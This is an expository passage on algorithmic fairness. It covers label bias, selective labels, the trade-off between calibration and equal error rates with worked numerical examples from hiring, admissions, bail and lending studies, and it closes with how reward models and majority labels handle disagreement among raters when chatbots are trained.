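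In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used data from one of the largest such studies to test a common method of making hiring models fair. For that study, researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, for work in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security. The invented applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers called back 19 percent of the youngest group and 14 percent of the two older groups combined.

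Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks, as a company might to automate its first round of selection. Each model selected the 16 percent of applicants with the highest scores, which matched the employers' overall callback rate. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones. A positive gap means that, among applicants labeled "no callback", the model selected younger ones at a higher rate than older ones.

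The common method is to even out the training data. The researchers randomly deleted older applicants who had received no callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. This seemed to overcorrect slightly when judged by the employers' own decisions. With a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, the gap went from 3.8 percentage points in favor of younger applicants to 3.1 points in favor of older ones.

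They then corrected the labels used for testing. For each résumé, a model estimated how much more likely a callback would be if the applicant were younger. Starting with the cases where age seemed to matter most, they changed younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and older applicants' rejections to callbacks until both groups had the same callback rate. When tested against the corrected labels, the supposedly fair random forest favored younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network trained on the same evened-out data favored them by 9.5 points.

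A small example in the paper shows how correcting labels can change the result so much. Two age groups each have 100 people who received no callback, and a model wrongly selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older ones, so their false-positive rates differ by 10 points. Now suppose that 20 other younger people received callbacks only because of their age, and that the model selected 15 of them. Their corrected labels are negative, so the younger group has 45 false positives among 120 negatives, or 37.5 percent. Suppose 20 of the older people missed callbacks because of their age, and that the model selected 15 of them. Their corrected labels are positive, so the older group has 5 false positives among 80 negatives, or about 6 percent. The gap is now about 31 points, although the model's predictions have not changed.

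The illusion grew when the data were less balanced. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, and the original experiment had made Spanish speakers equally common at all ages. Sariola and colleagues resampled the data so that 90 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of older ones spoke it. After the usual evening-out, the neural network appeared to favor older applicants by 11 points when measured against the employers' labels, but it favored younger ones by 27 points when measured against the corrected labels.

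Training the random forest on corrected labels as well reduced its gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points but made it slightly worse at ranking applicants. The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it against labels they had corrected with the same method. The correction also relies on models that predict individual callbacks poorly. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who did not, the models ranked the one who got the callback higher less than 60 percent of the time. The difference in callback rates by age is much more reliable, because it comes directly from the experiment.

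Even in an experiment, researchers have to decide which applicants are equally qualified before they can call a difference in callbacks discrimination. A real 65-year-old has usually worked for longer than a 30-year-old. If researchers give both the same short work history, the older applicant may appear to have an unexplained gap, but if they give the older one a longer history, the résumés differ in more than age. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of applicants' true quality, and no such record could exist here because the applicants were fictitious.

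### Outcomes only for those who got through

A university could instead track how its students do, but it would learn nothing about the applicants it rejected, a problem called selective labels. In the example of the biased panel, suppose that every qualified student would graduate and no unqualified one would. Then 90 percent of admitted students from group A would graduate, and 92 percent from group B. A model trained on these records would rate group B slightly higher, although the groups are equally qualified, because the panel held group B to a stricter standard and so admitted fewer unqualified students from it.

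A careless developer might fill the gaps by counting every rejected applicant as someone who did not graduate. The recorded graduation rates would then be 45 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, and the model would again reproduce the panel's prejudice. Depending on how the developer treats missing outcomes, the same panel's decisions can produce a model that leans toward group B or heavily against it.

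Bail decisions present the same problem, because a defendant jailed before trial has no chance to commit a crime outside or miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues examined whether a program could predict defendants' behavior better than judges. They could not assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something that wasn't in the file, such as a family that came to court to support the defendant.

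Researchers got around part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers know how all 90 defendants released by the lenient judge behaved, so they can have a program choose 10 it would have jailed. They can then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80, without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

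In one of the study's simulations, a program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. The study found that a program could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. But the comparison works only if the judges' caseloads are similar, and it provides no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail. The figures also describe a simulated policy, and real judges could have ignored the program's advice.

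Researchers are still working on the problem of selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them in a criminal justice setting. D'Amour explains that the records available for testing a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. Better statistical methods can extract more information from those records, but they cannot recover every missing outcome without assumptions.

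Even if the missing outcomes were filled in, they might not measure the right thing. Judges may care more about violent crime than about other offenses, or may want to avoid widening racial inequality, so a program can predict crime better than they do and still make decisions they have good reason to reject. Balagopalan and colleagues cite bail as a case where courts use a factual prediction to reach a normative judgment.

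When the outcome a model predicts is a biased label, as arrests can be, extra information can make the model worse. Suppose that 40 percent of the people released in each of two neighborhoods commit another offense. Police catch three-quarters of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second, so 30 percent of the people released in the first are arrested again, and 10 percent in the second. A model that ignores neighborhood predicts 20 percent for everyone. That is too low as an estimate of offending, but it correctly treats the neighborhoods alike. A model that includes neighborhood predicts 30 percent for the first and 10 percent for the second. It is right about arrests, but it rates people in the first neighborhood as three times as risky as people in the second, who offend equally often.

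Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, develop this point with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county. They trained simpler and more complex models to predict later arrests, then tested them against simulated later offenses, because nobody has a full record of real ones. Leaving out a feature can improve predictions of the true outcome, offending, even as it worsens predictions of the recorded one, arrest. The result depends on their assumptions about how offending leads to arrest, and a developer would still have to decide which features to drop.

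### Predicting from experts' criteria

One answer is to use only the features that experts consider relevant. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tests this on 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had given each application a score from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and then added bias to them, raising men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowering women's by the same amount, with *b* increasing in steps from 0 to 2.5. Because they had the original scores, they could check whether a model trained on the altered ones still found the applicants who had originally scored highest.

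The first models used text embeddings, which turn each document into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The researchers did not include gender as a feature, but it was easy to recover from the embeddings. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could correctly identify which was which 99.6 percent of the time. As *b* rose, women's share of the top fifth of applicants fell, and it was close to zero at *b* = 2.5. The average original score of the selected class also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

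Isley and colleagues derive a formula for how much of the prejudice a model inherits. They take each application and make a male and a female version by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions is

gap = baseline gap + 2b × g

The baseline gap is the gap that a model trained on the original scores would show. The factor *g* is the average difference between the male and female versions in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the features contain no information about the applicant's name and pronouns, *g* is zero and none of the added prejudice affects the model's scores through them. For the text embeddings, *g* was 0.91 and the baseline gap was −0.64, so with a *b* of 1 the same application would score about 1.2 points higher with a man's name and pronouns than with a woman's.

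Even with the cues removed from the documents, models could still distinguish men from women 81 percent of the time from subtler patterns in the text. So the researchers worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that matter in an application, such as grades in calculus, years of work in each sector and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. Language models then scored every application on each item. Models that used only these scores showed almost no gap between male and female versions, whatever the value of *b*. They also chose classes with better gender balance and higher original scores than any of the alternatives did.

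Adding the text embeddings back to the 396 items made a model better at predicting the altered scores and worse at predicting the original ones. This matches the arrest example, in which the extra feature helped only with the biased label. A developer who had only the altered scores to compare the models would have chosen the one that was worse at predicting the original scores.

The baseline gap of −0.64 is a reason for caution when using a model as evidence that a panel was biased. Even with no added prejudice, the text model gave female versions higher scores. Yet the officers' original scores for men and women differed by only 0.17 points once the researchers accounted for the 396 items, too little to distinguish from chance. A more likely explanation than favoritism by the officers is that the embeddings missed some strengths that were more common among women, so the model used signs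 of gender as a proxy for them. When the researchers tried to remove the apparent bias by averaging each applicant's male and female scores, they penalized women for an advantage that the officers had probably never given them.

The study is a good test of one kind of label bias, in which judges mark people up or down for being men or women. It can't show whether the officers' original scores were fair, because it uses them as the truth. The criteria also had an advantage in recovering those scores, because they came from the school's own scoring guide and the researchers revised them with the officers' help when an early model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgments. If the officers undervalue some kind of experience, the criteria may undervalue or omit it too.

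Prejudice can also enter through the weight a panel gives to a legitimate criterion. Isley and colleagues give the example of a model trained on labels that are biased against women. If women do more public service, the model may learn to give it too little weight, which would hurt women without using any sign of their gender. In another simulation, the researchers added points for applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The model based on criteria still scored male and female versions alike, but because a student's major was one of the criteria, the quality of the class it chose fell as the bonus grew.

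The criteria would therefore help group B in the earlier example if the panel marked applicants down for belonging to that group. They would help much less if the panel undervalued the colleges or jobs common in group B. To detect that, the university would have to know how much those colleges and jobs should count. Isley and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on which factors admissions should reward, and they mention that the weight of leadership experience depends on context. If a panel gives leadership a lot of weight and men have had more chances to lead, its decisions may be a fair measure of merit for a school that wants to train managers but a biased one for a school that wants to train researchers.

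## How large the trade-off is and how far it can be avoided

A court or university that trusts its labels still has to decide how much the conflict between calibration and equal error rates matters. The original theorems show that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model must fail at least one of these two criteria. But the resulting gap between groups could be one percentage point, which few people would mind, or thirty.

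### A formula for the size of the conflict

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation that links two kinds of unfairness to a model's accuracy. *Miscalibration* here is the difference between groups A and B in the share of people with a given score who turn out positive. *Imbalance* is the difference in average score between members of A and B who have the same outcome. The equation is

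weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = MSE × (s₁ − s₀)

MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0). Group A makes up a share s₁ of all positives and a share s₀ of all negatives. The weight on each difference is the share of the population with that score or outcome, times group A's share of those people, times group B's share. A difference therefore counts most when it affects many people and both groups are well represented among them.

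The proof uses covariance, which measures how closely two quantities go together. Write C for the covariance of outcome and membership in group A, and D for the covariance of score and membership in group A. Elzayn and Goldin assume that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, so the average outcome at each score equals the score. Any difference between C and D must then come from people who have the same score but different chances of being positive in the two groups:

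weighted miscalibration = C − D

Scores can go together with group membership for two reasons. Positives usually score higher than negatives and may be more common in group A, and people with the same outcome may score differently in the two groups. Only the latter is imbalance. If *p* is the base rate of the whole population, *y* the average score of positives and *x* the average score of negatives, then

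weighted imbalance = D − p(1−p)(s₁−s₀)(y−x)

C equals p(1−p)(s₁−s₀), so adding the two equations removes D and leaves

p(1−p)(1−y+x) × (s₁−s₀)

The part before the multiplication sign is the mean squared error. Someone with a calibrated score of *z* has an expected squared error of *z*(1−*z*), and the average of this over everyone is (1−*p*)*x*. Calibration also requires (1−*p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, so *p*(1−*y*) equals (1−*p*)*x*. Because the two are equal, their weighted average is also the mean squared error. With weights of 1−*p* on *p*(1−*y*) and *p* on (1−*p*)*x*, that average is *p*(1−*p*)(1−*y*+*x*).

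If a model has no miscalibration and no imbalance, the left side of the equation is zero, so either the error is zero or the groups have equal base rates. This is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Suppose the mean squared error is 0.20 and group A makes up 60 percent of positives and 40 percent of negatives. The total is then 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04. The table shows two models that reach this total in different ways. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 60 and 40 percent. Both models give a score of 1 or 0 only to people whose outcome they can predict with certainty, and 0.5 to everyone else.

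| | Calibrated model, A | Calibrated model, B | Balanced model, A | Balanced model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who score 1 | 200 | 0 | 120 | 80 |
| People who score 0.5 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| People who score 0 | 0 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Positives among people who score 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Average score of positives | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

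Swapping one model for the other would only move the unfairness. The calibrated model is unfair only in its average scores, which are 0.17 higher in group A than in group B for both positives and negatives. The balanced model's average scores are equal across the groups, but a score of 0.5 means a 60 percent chance in group A and a 40 percent chance in group B.

Halving the error to 0.10 would halve the total to 0.02. Each model would then predict the outcomes of 600 people in each group with certainty, instead of 200. The calibrated model's gaps in average score would shrink to 0.08. In the balanced model, a score of 0.5 would still correspond to a different outcome rate in each group, but half as many people would have that score. Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict between calibration and balance.

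A small total doesn't prove that a model is fair, because positive and negative differences cancel in the equation. In the earlier example, two groups have equal base rates, but one has scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Positives score 0.30 higher on average in the first group than in the second, and negatives score 0.30 lower. The total is therefore zero, even though the error rates are four times as high in the second group. Elzayn and Goldin say they do not mean that such offsets are ethically acceptable. The total is also zero for a model that perfectly copies a prejudiced panel's judgments, because the equation takes the labels as given.

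They tested the equation on COMPAS and on three other standard datasets, about incomes, German borrowers and a bank's marketing calls. As they gave their models more features, both the error and total unfairness fell, closely following the equation. They then tried several popular methods for making models fairer. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and because they also tended to make predictions less accurate, total unfairness usually grew. On COMPAS, for example, reducing the imbalance among people who were arrested again increased it among people who were not.

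### The price of equal false positive rates

The equation doesn't show how many additional crimes or unnecessary detentions a correction would cause. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues made an early estimate in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, and it was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. They then compared several rules that each detained 30 percent of defendants.

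The rule that prevented the most violent crime used one cutoff for everyone. It detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. Each of the other rules used different cutoffs for different groups to remove one kind of disparity.

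| What the rule makes equal | Detainees who would go free under the single cutoff | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A court would detain 300 out of 1,000 defendants under any of these rules. To equalize false positive rates, it would detain about 42 people whom the single cutoff would release, and release the same number of riskier people. This would harm both the 42 people detained and the victims of the additional crimes. The estimate covers only false positive rates, and equalizing false negative rates as well would restrict the court further.

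The 7 percent increase is measured against the best rule the researchers could find, not against judges' actual decisions. A court that moved from unaided judges to the rule with equal false positive rates might still see less crime, since much larger reductions were possible in the bail simulations described earlier. The estimate also depends on keeping the number of detainees fixed, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a county could offer released defendants social services or replace detention with supervision.

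### Passing every test approximately

Few people would insist that two groups' error rates match exactly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) showed that if small differences are acceptable, a large set of models can meet several conflicting tests at once, and concluded that this is "much more possible than was previously believed". It is easier for more accurate models, as the formula suggests. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues) introduced a method to search for models that come close to passing three tests together: demographic parity, equal error rates and equal positive predictive values.

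Chouldechova's identity implies that accepting small gaps between groups on several measures can avoid large gaps on any of them. In ProPublica's data, the two groups have base rates of 51 and 39 percent. If the positive predictive values were 65 and 60 percent and the false negative rates were 40 and 35 percent, the false positive rates would be about 34 and 28 percent. None of these three measures would differ between the groups by more than about six points, whereas ProPublica found gaps of 22 points in false positive rates and 20 points in false negative rates. Such a program is mathematically possible, but it may not be possible to build one from the available records.

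Someone still has to decide whether a six-point gap is small enough. In a county with 10,000 harmless defendants in each group, it would mean about 600 more false positives in one group than in the other. The method also works less well when base rates are further apart. With base rates of 50 and 25 percent, as in the earlier examples, five-point differences in the other two measures can still leave false positive rates of 16 and 8 percent.

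### Corrections after training

Institutions often buy models that they cannot retrain, so they can only adjust the output. A common tool for this, in the free software library Fairlearn, sets a separate, sometimes randomized, cutoff for each group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested it in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer lending, farm lending, health care, education and a general collection of test data. Two evaluations used the same law school records, so there were seven independent sources.

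Narla first used the tool to make the groups' rates of positive predictions equal, and measured the gap between the most and least favored groups. Each case was one model on one dataset. The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points. In farm lending, for example, one model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

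The five failures among the large gaps mostly reflect how Narla measured them. Four came from the COMPAS and income data, where tiny groups determined the result. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap for every model in both datasets. In the fifth failure, the gap for a model of students' grades rose from 24 to 36 points. Narla had chosen the model's cutoffs on the same records used to train it, and choosing them on separate records brought the gap below one point.

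This is good evidence that separate cutoffs can shrink large gaps, at least at the time of testing. The evidence that they harm nearly fair models is much weaker, because the four cases come from only two lending datasets. Small gaps also have little room to shrink, so chance alone would make some of them grow.

The corrections worsened the models' predictions by widely varying amounts. In one of the law school evaluations, two models both cut their gap from about 34 points to about 1, but one lost 16 points of accuracy and the other lost 1. Some of this loss arose because the tool gave equal weight to errors on positives and negatives, while the original models did not. In consumer lending, a model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for people in the poorest quarter as for people in the richest. The correction made the two rates almost equal by raising both, so the model flagged far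 more low-income borrowers than before. It now predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers at every income level, though only about 20 percent of borrowers actually defaulted.

When Narla required equal error rates instead, the largest gap for one of the law school models fell from 53 points to less than 1. Narla did not measure whether a positive prediction remained equally reliable in each group, which is where Elzayn and Goldin's formula suggests the trade-off would appear.

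### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

As an earlier example showed, scores can sometimes be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds the most accurate scores of this kind. On COMPAS data, the algorithm removed the disparity in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. On lending data, it gave lenders more profit and creditworthy people a better chance of a loan than the common practice of leaving out sensitive features did.

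The method relies on a decision maker who sees only the score and applies one cutoff to everyone. Since the scores are calibrated, the decision maker has no reason to treat the groups differently. This answers Morgan and Pass's worry about rational users, as long as the decision maker can't get more detailed information.

To equalize error rates between groups while keeping the scores calibrated, a developer may have to leave some of what it knows out of the scores. Suppose the developer can identify 1,000 people in group A with a 90 percent risk and another 1,000 with a 10 percent risk. If the court detains everyone who scores above 50 percent, group A's error rates are 10 percent. Group B has a lower base rate, and the best scores for it give error rates of 20 percent. To match them, the developer could move 125 people from each half of group A into the other and score the new halves at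 80 and 20 percent. The scores are still calibrated, and both groups now have error rates of 20 percent. But the court will detain 125 people whom the developer knows to be low risk, and nobody in group B is better off.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* acknowledges that equalizing error rates generally requires less accurate decisions, and that calibration does not reduce this loss of accuracy. An earlier paper, *On Fairness and Calibration*, proved a similar result for scores alone. Calibrated scores can satisfy only one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates, and no method of satisfying it works better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions.

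### A weaker form of calibration

Philosophers have also looked for a weaker version of calibration that is compatible with equal error rates. Eva's base rate tracking is weaker but still conflicts with equal error rates, while a criterion called *Spanning* is compatible with them. Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores the model gives to members of that group. If 25 percent of a group is positive and everyone in it scores at least 0.3, the model fails Spanning because it overestimates the group's overall risk.

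Every calibrated model passes, because its average score for each group equals that group's base rate. But the balanced model in the table also passes. Its scores range from 0 to 1 in both groups, which includes the base rates of 60 and 40 percent. Positives have the same average score in both groups, and so do negatives.

Spanning lacks most of what makes calibration useful. A judge who knows only that a program satisfies spanning can't tell what a score of 0.5 means for anyone. A developer could also satisfy it by giving one person in each group a 0 and another a 1, whatever the other scores were. Its defenders present it only as a minimum requirement and reply that a developer who assigned scores carelessly would probably fail the test of equal error rates. That is fair, but it means relying almost entirely on equal error rates to constrain the scores.

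### Rules that change behavior

The theorems assume that base rates are fixed. But people who know how an institution will judge them may change what they do, and if this makes the base rates equal, the conflict disappears. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, prove that an institution in their model can always make the base rates equal, provided it can adjust what its decisions are worth to each group.

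Suppose a tax office's program clears 80 percent of honest filers and 20 percent of dishonest ones in each of two groups, A and B. Honesty then raises a person's chance of clearance by 60 percentage points. If clearance is worth $1,000, honesty is worth $600, so people will file honestly if it costs them less than that. Half of group A can do so for under $600. Honesty costs more in group B, perhaps because people there have more complicated incomes and no accountant, so it must be worth $1,200 before half of them will file honestly. If the office makes clearance worth $2,000 to group B, half of each group will file honestly. The rates of honesty are then equal, and a clearance is correct 80 percent of the time in both groups.

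The office has achieved this by attaching different consequences to the same decision. If it uses fines, a person in group B who fails the check pays twice as much as a person in group A who fails it. A larger reward for group B would be easier to defend, but group A could still object.

Penn and Patty also work out when unequal consequences are unavoidable. If honesty costs more throughout group B, so that a smaller share of B than of A can be honest at every level of cost, equal consequences cannot produce equal base rates. The office can meet both statistical tests with equal consequences, and without discouraging honesty, only if there is some level of cost, zero or higher, at which the same share of each group can be honest. There may be no such level when one group is at a disadvantage throughout.

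The approach suits ongoing behavior, such as paying taxes or following safety rules. Penn and Patty exclude cases where the behavior has already happened or cannot change in response, such as criminal records and medical diagnoses. It would not help a university that models its panel's past decisions.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The original theorems also assume that every case is either positive or negative. Many judgments are finer, such as a mark from 0 to 100, and Elzayn and Goldin give an example of this kind in which the conflict disappears. In a version of their example with essay marks, the marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a model can tell only whether an essay belongs in the lower or the upper half. It predicts 25 for the lower half and 75 for the upper half. Group A wrote 90 percent of the essays in the upper half and 10 percent of those in the lower half,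 and within each half the two groups' marks have the same distribution.

Group A's average mark is 70 and group B's is 30. The predictions are often wrong by 20 points or more. Yet in both groups, essays with a prediction of 75 have an average mark of 75, and an essay that deserves a 60 gets a prediction of 75. The model is calibrated and balanced even though it is imperfect and the groups differ.

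The example avoids the conflict because the model is given the only thing about an essay that is related to the author's group. If group A's essays were also better within the upper half, a prediction of 75 would be too low for A and too high for B. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns when two conditions both hold. The first is that, as the mark rises, group A's share of the essays either never falls or never rises. The second is that the average prediction never changes by more than the mark does. The example violates the second condition, since the prediction jumps from 25 to 75 as the mark passes 50. Real models usually pull their predictions toward the average, so many of them will meet this condition.

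Institutions also tend to turn marks into yes-or-no decisions, which brings back the conflict that finer marks avoided. If the university passes essays with a mark of 60 or more, the model's best prediction is that an essay in the upper half has an 80 percent chance of passing and an essay in the lower half has none. Among essays that fail, the average predicted chance of passing is then 51 percent in group A and 2 percent in group B.

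A more accurate model always has less total unfairness when there are only two possible outcomes, but it can have more when the outcomes are more detailed, as with marks. The total then depends on whether the model's errors are concentrated at the marks where one group is most common.

### The Pokémon theorem

Researchers keep proposing new fairness tests, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of tests can establish that a model is fair.

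According to the theorem, if the two groups' features have different distributions, a model that passes every test on a finite list always fails another test of the same kind. Each test compares the two groups' averages of some function of the features, such as the model's decision. These functions come from a class rich enough to tell any two distributions apart. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

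A test for one kind of difference between groups can miss others. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 50, while half of group B has 40 and half has 60. The averages are equal, so a test that compares averages would miss the difference in spread. Adding a test for equal spread would catch it, but two other groups could have the same average and spread and still differ in how many people have very high scores.

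The theorem shows that passing a list of tests doesn't prove that the groups' data are the same, which is a much weaker claim than that such a model is unfair. A difference between groups in the share of applicants who studied chemistry would count as a failed test, but few people would call that unfair by itself. People who think fairness requires only calibration, or only equal error rates, don't need the groups' data to be the same. A finite list of tests can also be enough when the possible differences are limited. If an admissions file recorded only three yes-or-no facts, comparing the groups' shares of the eight possible kinds of file would cover every possible difference.

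Longer lists of tests are still useful. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the largest difference the tests can miss shrinks as developers add well-chosen ones. On COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two best tests was too small to measure.

### Removing group information from the data

Some developers try to transform the data so that any model trained on them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, the transformation removes everything useful for prediction if the transformed features have the same distribution in both groups overall, among positives, and among negatives.

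Like the predictions discussed earlier, features can satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates only if they are unrelated to the outcome. For example, if strong letters met both conditions, they would be as common among negatives as among positives. Features that meet only one condition can still be informative.

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) note that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it doesn't require knowing the true outcomes. Since demographic parity can conflict with equalized odds, they recommend comparing groups' base rates before enforcing it on yes-or-no predictions.

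Developers can keep some predictive power if they accept some unfairness. For yes-or-no predictions, let *ε* be the gap between the groups in the share predicted positive, and *ρ* the larger of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that in each group, the share of positives the model flags minus the share of negatives it flags is at most

(ε + ρ) / (difference in base rates)

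With base rates of 50 and 25 percent, a model that flags 80 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives must have *ε* + *ρ* of at least 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 percentage points. A model described earlier, with error rates of 20 percent in both groups, reaches this minimum, since it flags 50 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other. If the base rates were 50 and 45 percent, the minimum for the same predictive power would be only 3 points.

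The researchers tested the limit on COMPAS and two income datasets. None of the existing methods for cleaning features exceeded it, and most fell well short, so developers could often keep more predictive power for the same amount of unfairness. The best rules with equal error rates reduced predictive power only for the group that was easier to predict, as in the example of the 125 low-risk people.

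### Unequal difficulty and limited data

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) studies a simpler kind of fairness and finds limits even there. It takes any measure of how bad a model's mistakes are and divides the average for people outside a given subgroup by the average for people inside it. A ratio of 1 means that both groups fare equally well.

One theorem applies when even the best possible rule makes some errors in the subgroup. Suppose 20 percent of patients have a condition that makes their outcomes hard to predict. The best possible rule has an error rate of 30 percent for them and 5 percent for everyone else, or 10 percent overall. Since no rule can lower the 30 percent rate, the only way to make the two rates equal is to raise the 5 percent rate to 30 percent, which triples the overall rate.

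Accuracy and equal error rates conflict only when one group is harder to predict than the other. If the lowest possible error rate were 10 percent in both groups, a rule that reached it in both would have equal error rates and be as accurate as possible. Even when the two goals conflict, a hospital may have no reason to want equal error rates if the only way to get them is to make more mistakes about patients in the group that is easier to predict. Than therefore goes too far in taking the result to mean that any rule is either bad or unfair.

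Another theorem covers yes-or-no prediction tasks in which a perfect rule exists and the data contain no errors. It requires that some probability distribution over the possible cases gives every single case a probability of zero. Then, for any learning method and any number of training cases, there is a task on which the expected ratio is at least one quarter. To avoid dividing by zero, Than replaces the subgroup's error rate with a fixed minimum *c* whenever the rate is below *c*.

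This is weaker evidence of unfairness than it may seem, since a ratio of at least one quarter could be 1, which would mean equal error rates. This ratio bound mainly reflects the no-free-lunch result that every method does badly on some task. Than also argues that insisting on near-equality can require exponentially more data, because the worst-case overall error is at least *c*(1−*b*)/4, where *b* is the subgroup's share of the population. But this error bound holds for every *c* up to 1, and the overall error doesn't depend on *c*, so the worst case is at least (1−*b*)/4 regardless of the amount of data or the standard of fairness. In practice, developers avoid this worst case by making assumptions about the task.

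The remaining theorem is more useful to developers. It applies when every model of the kind a developer has chosen makes some mistakes in a subgroup, even if a different kind of model would not. For example, a formula that adds up features, as GRADE's did, might work well for most applicants but badly for career changers, if work experience and grades mean something different in combination. Training on more files would not help, and forcing the error rates to be equal would only make the predictions worse for everyone else. A more flexible formula, or a feature that records the career change, could reduce the errors for career changers without adding any for other applicants.

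## Whose judgments a language model learns to predict

The Texas records contained one decision for each applicant, even when the committee had disagreed. Chatbot developers collect separate judgments from many people, who often disagree about which of two answers is better, so the developers have to decide whose judgment their model should predict.

### From ratings to a chatbot

A *language model* estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text, so it learns to predict what people tend to write. To turn it into a useful chatbot, they commonly have people compare several of its answers to the same question. A second program, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer.

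Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual method. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, called its reward. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and if the first answer's reward is 0.85 higher, it is 70 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if 70 percent of raters prefer the first answer, the best-fitting difference is 0.85.

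The reward model can therefore record a split among raters accurately, but the next step may hide it. Developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards without moving too far from its original behavior. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this step approximates:

new probability = original probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

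Here *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *β* sets how much the rewards count. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and 70 percent of raters prefer the first. With a *β* of 1, it will give the first answer 70 percent of the time. With a *β* of 5, it will do so 98.6 percent of the time. It will then almost never give the answer that the other 30 percent prefer, even though the reward model predicted their preferences correctly.

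### Ten raters who disagree

Suppose ten people, seven from group A and three from group B, judge whether each of 100 online comments is acceptable. All ten agree on 80 comments, but the two groups give opposite verdicts on the other 20. A developer trains a model on the majority's verdicts, and it learns to predict them perfectly.

| The model compared with | Agreement on all 100 | Agreement on the 20 disputed |
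|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 100% | 100% |
| Any rater from group A | 100% | 100% |
| Any rater from group B | 80% | 0% |
| A rater chosen at random | 94% | 70% |

An accuracy test that uses the majority labels will find no errors. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would change nothing. If the developer had hired three people from group A and seven from group B, the model would match group B's judgments on all 20 disputed comments, and it would still score 100 percent on the test.

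The developer could choose a different target.

| What the model predicts | Result for a disputed comment | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdict | Group A's verdict | Whether the larger group should always prevail |
| The spread of verdicts | 70% to 30% | What to do when only one verdict is possible |
| Each rater's verdict | A different verdict for each group | Whose verdict applies to whom |
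| A vote that weights the groups equally | A tie | Which groups count, and how much |

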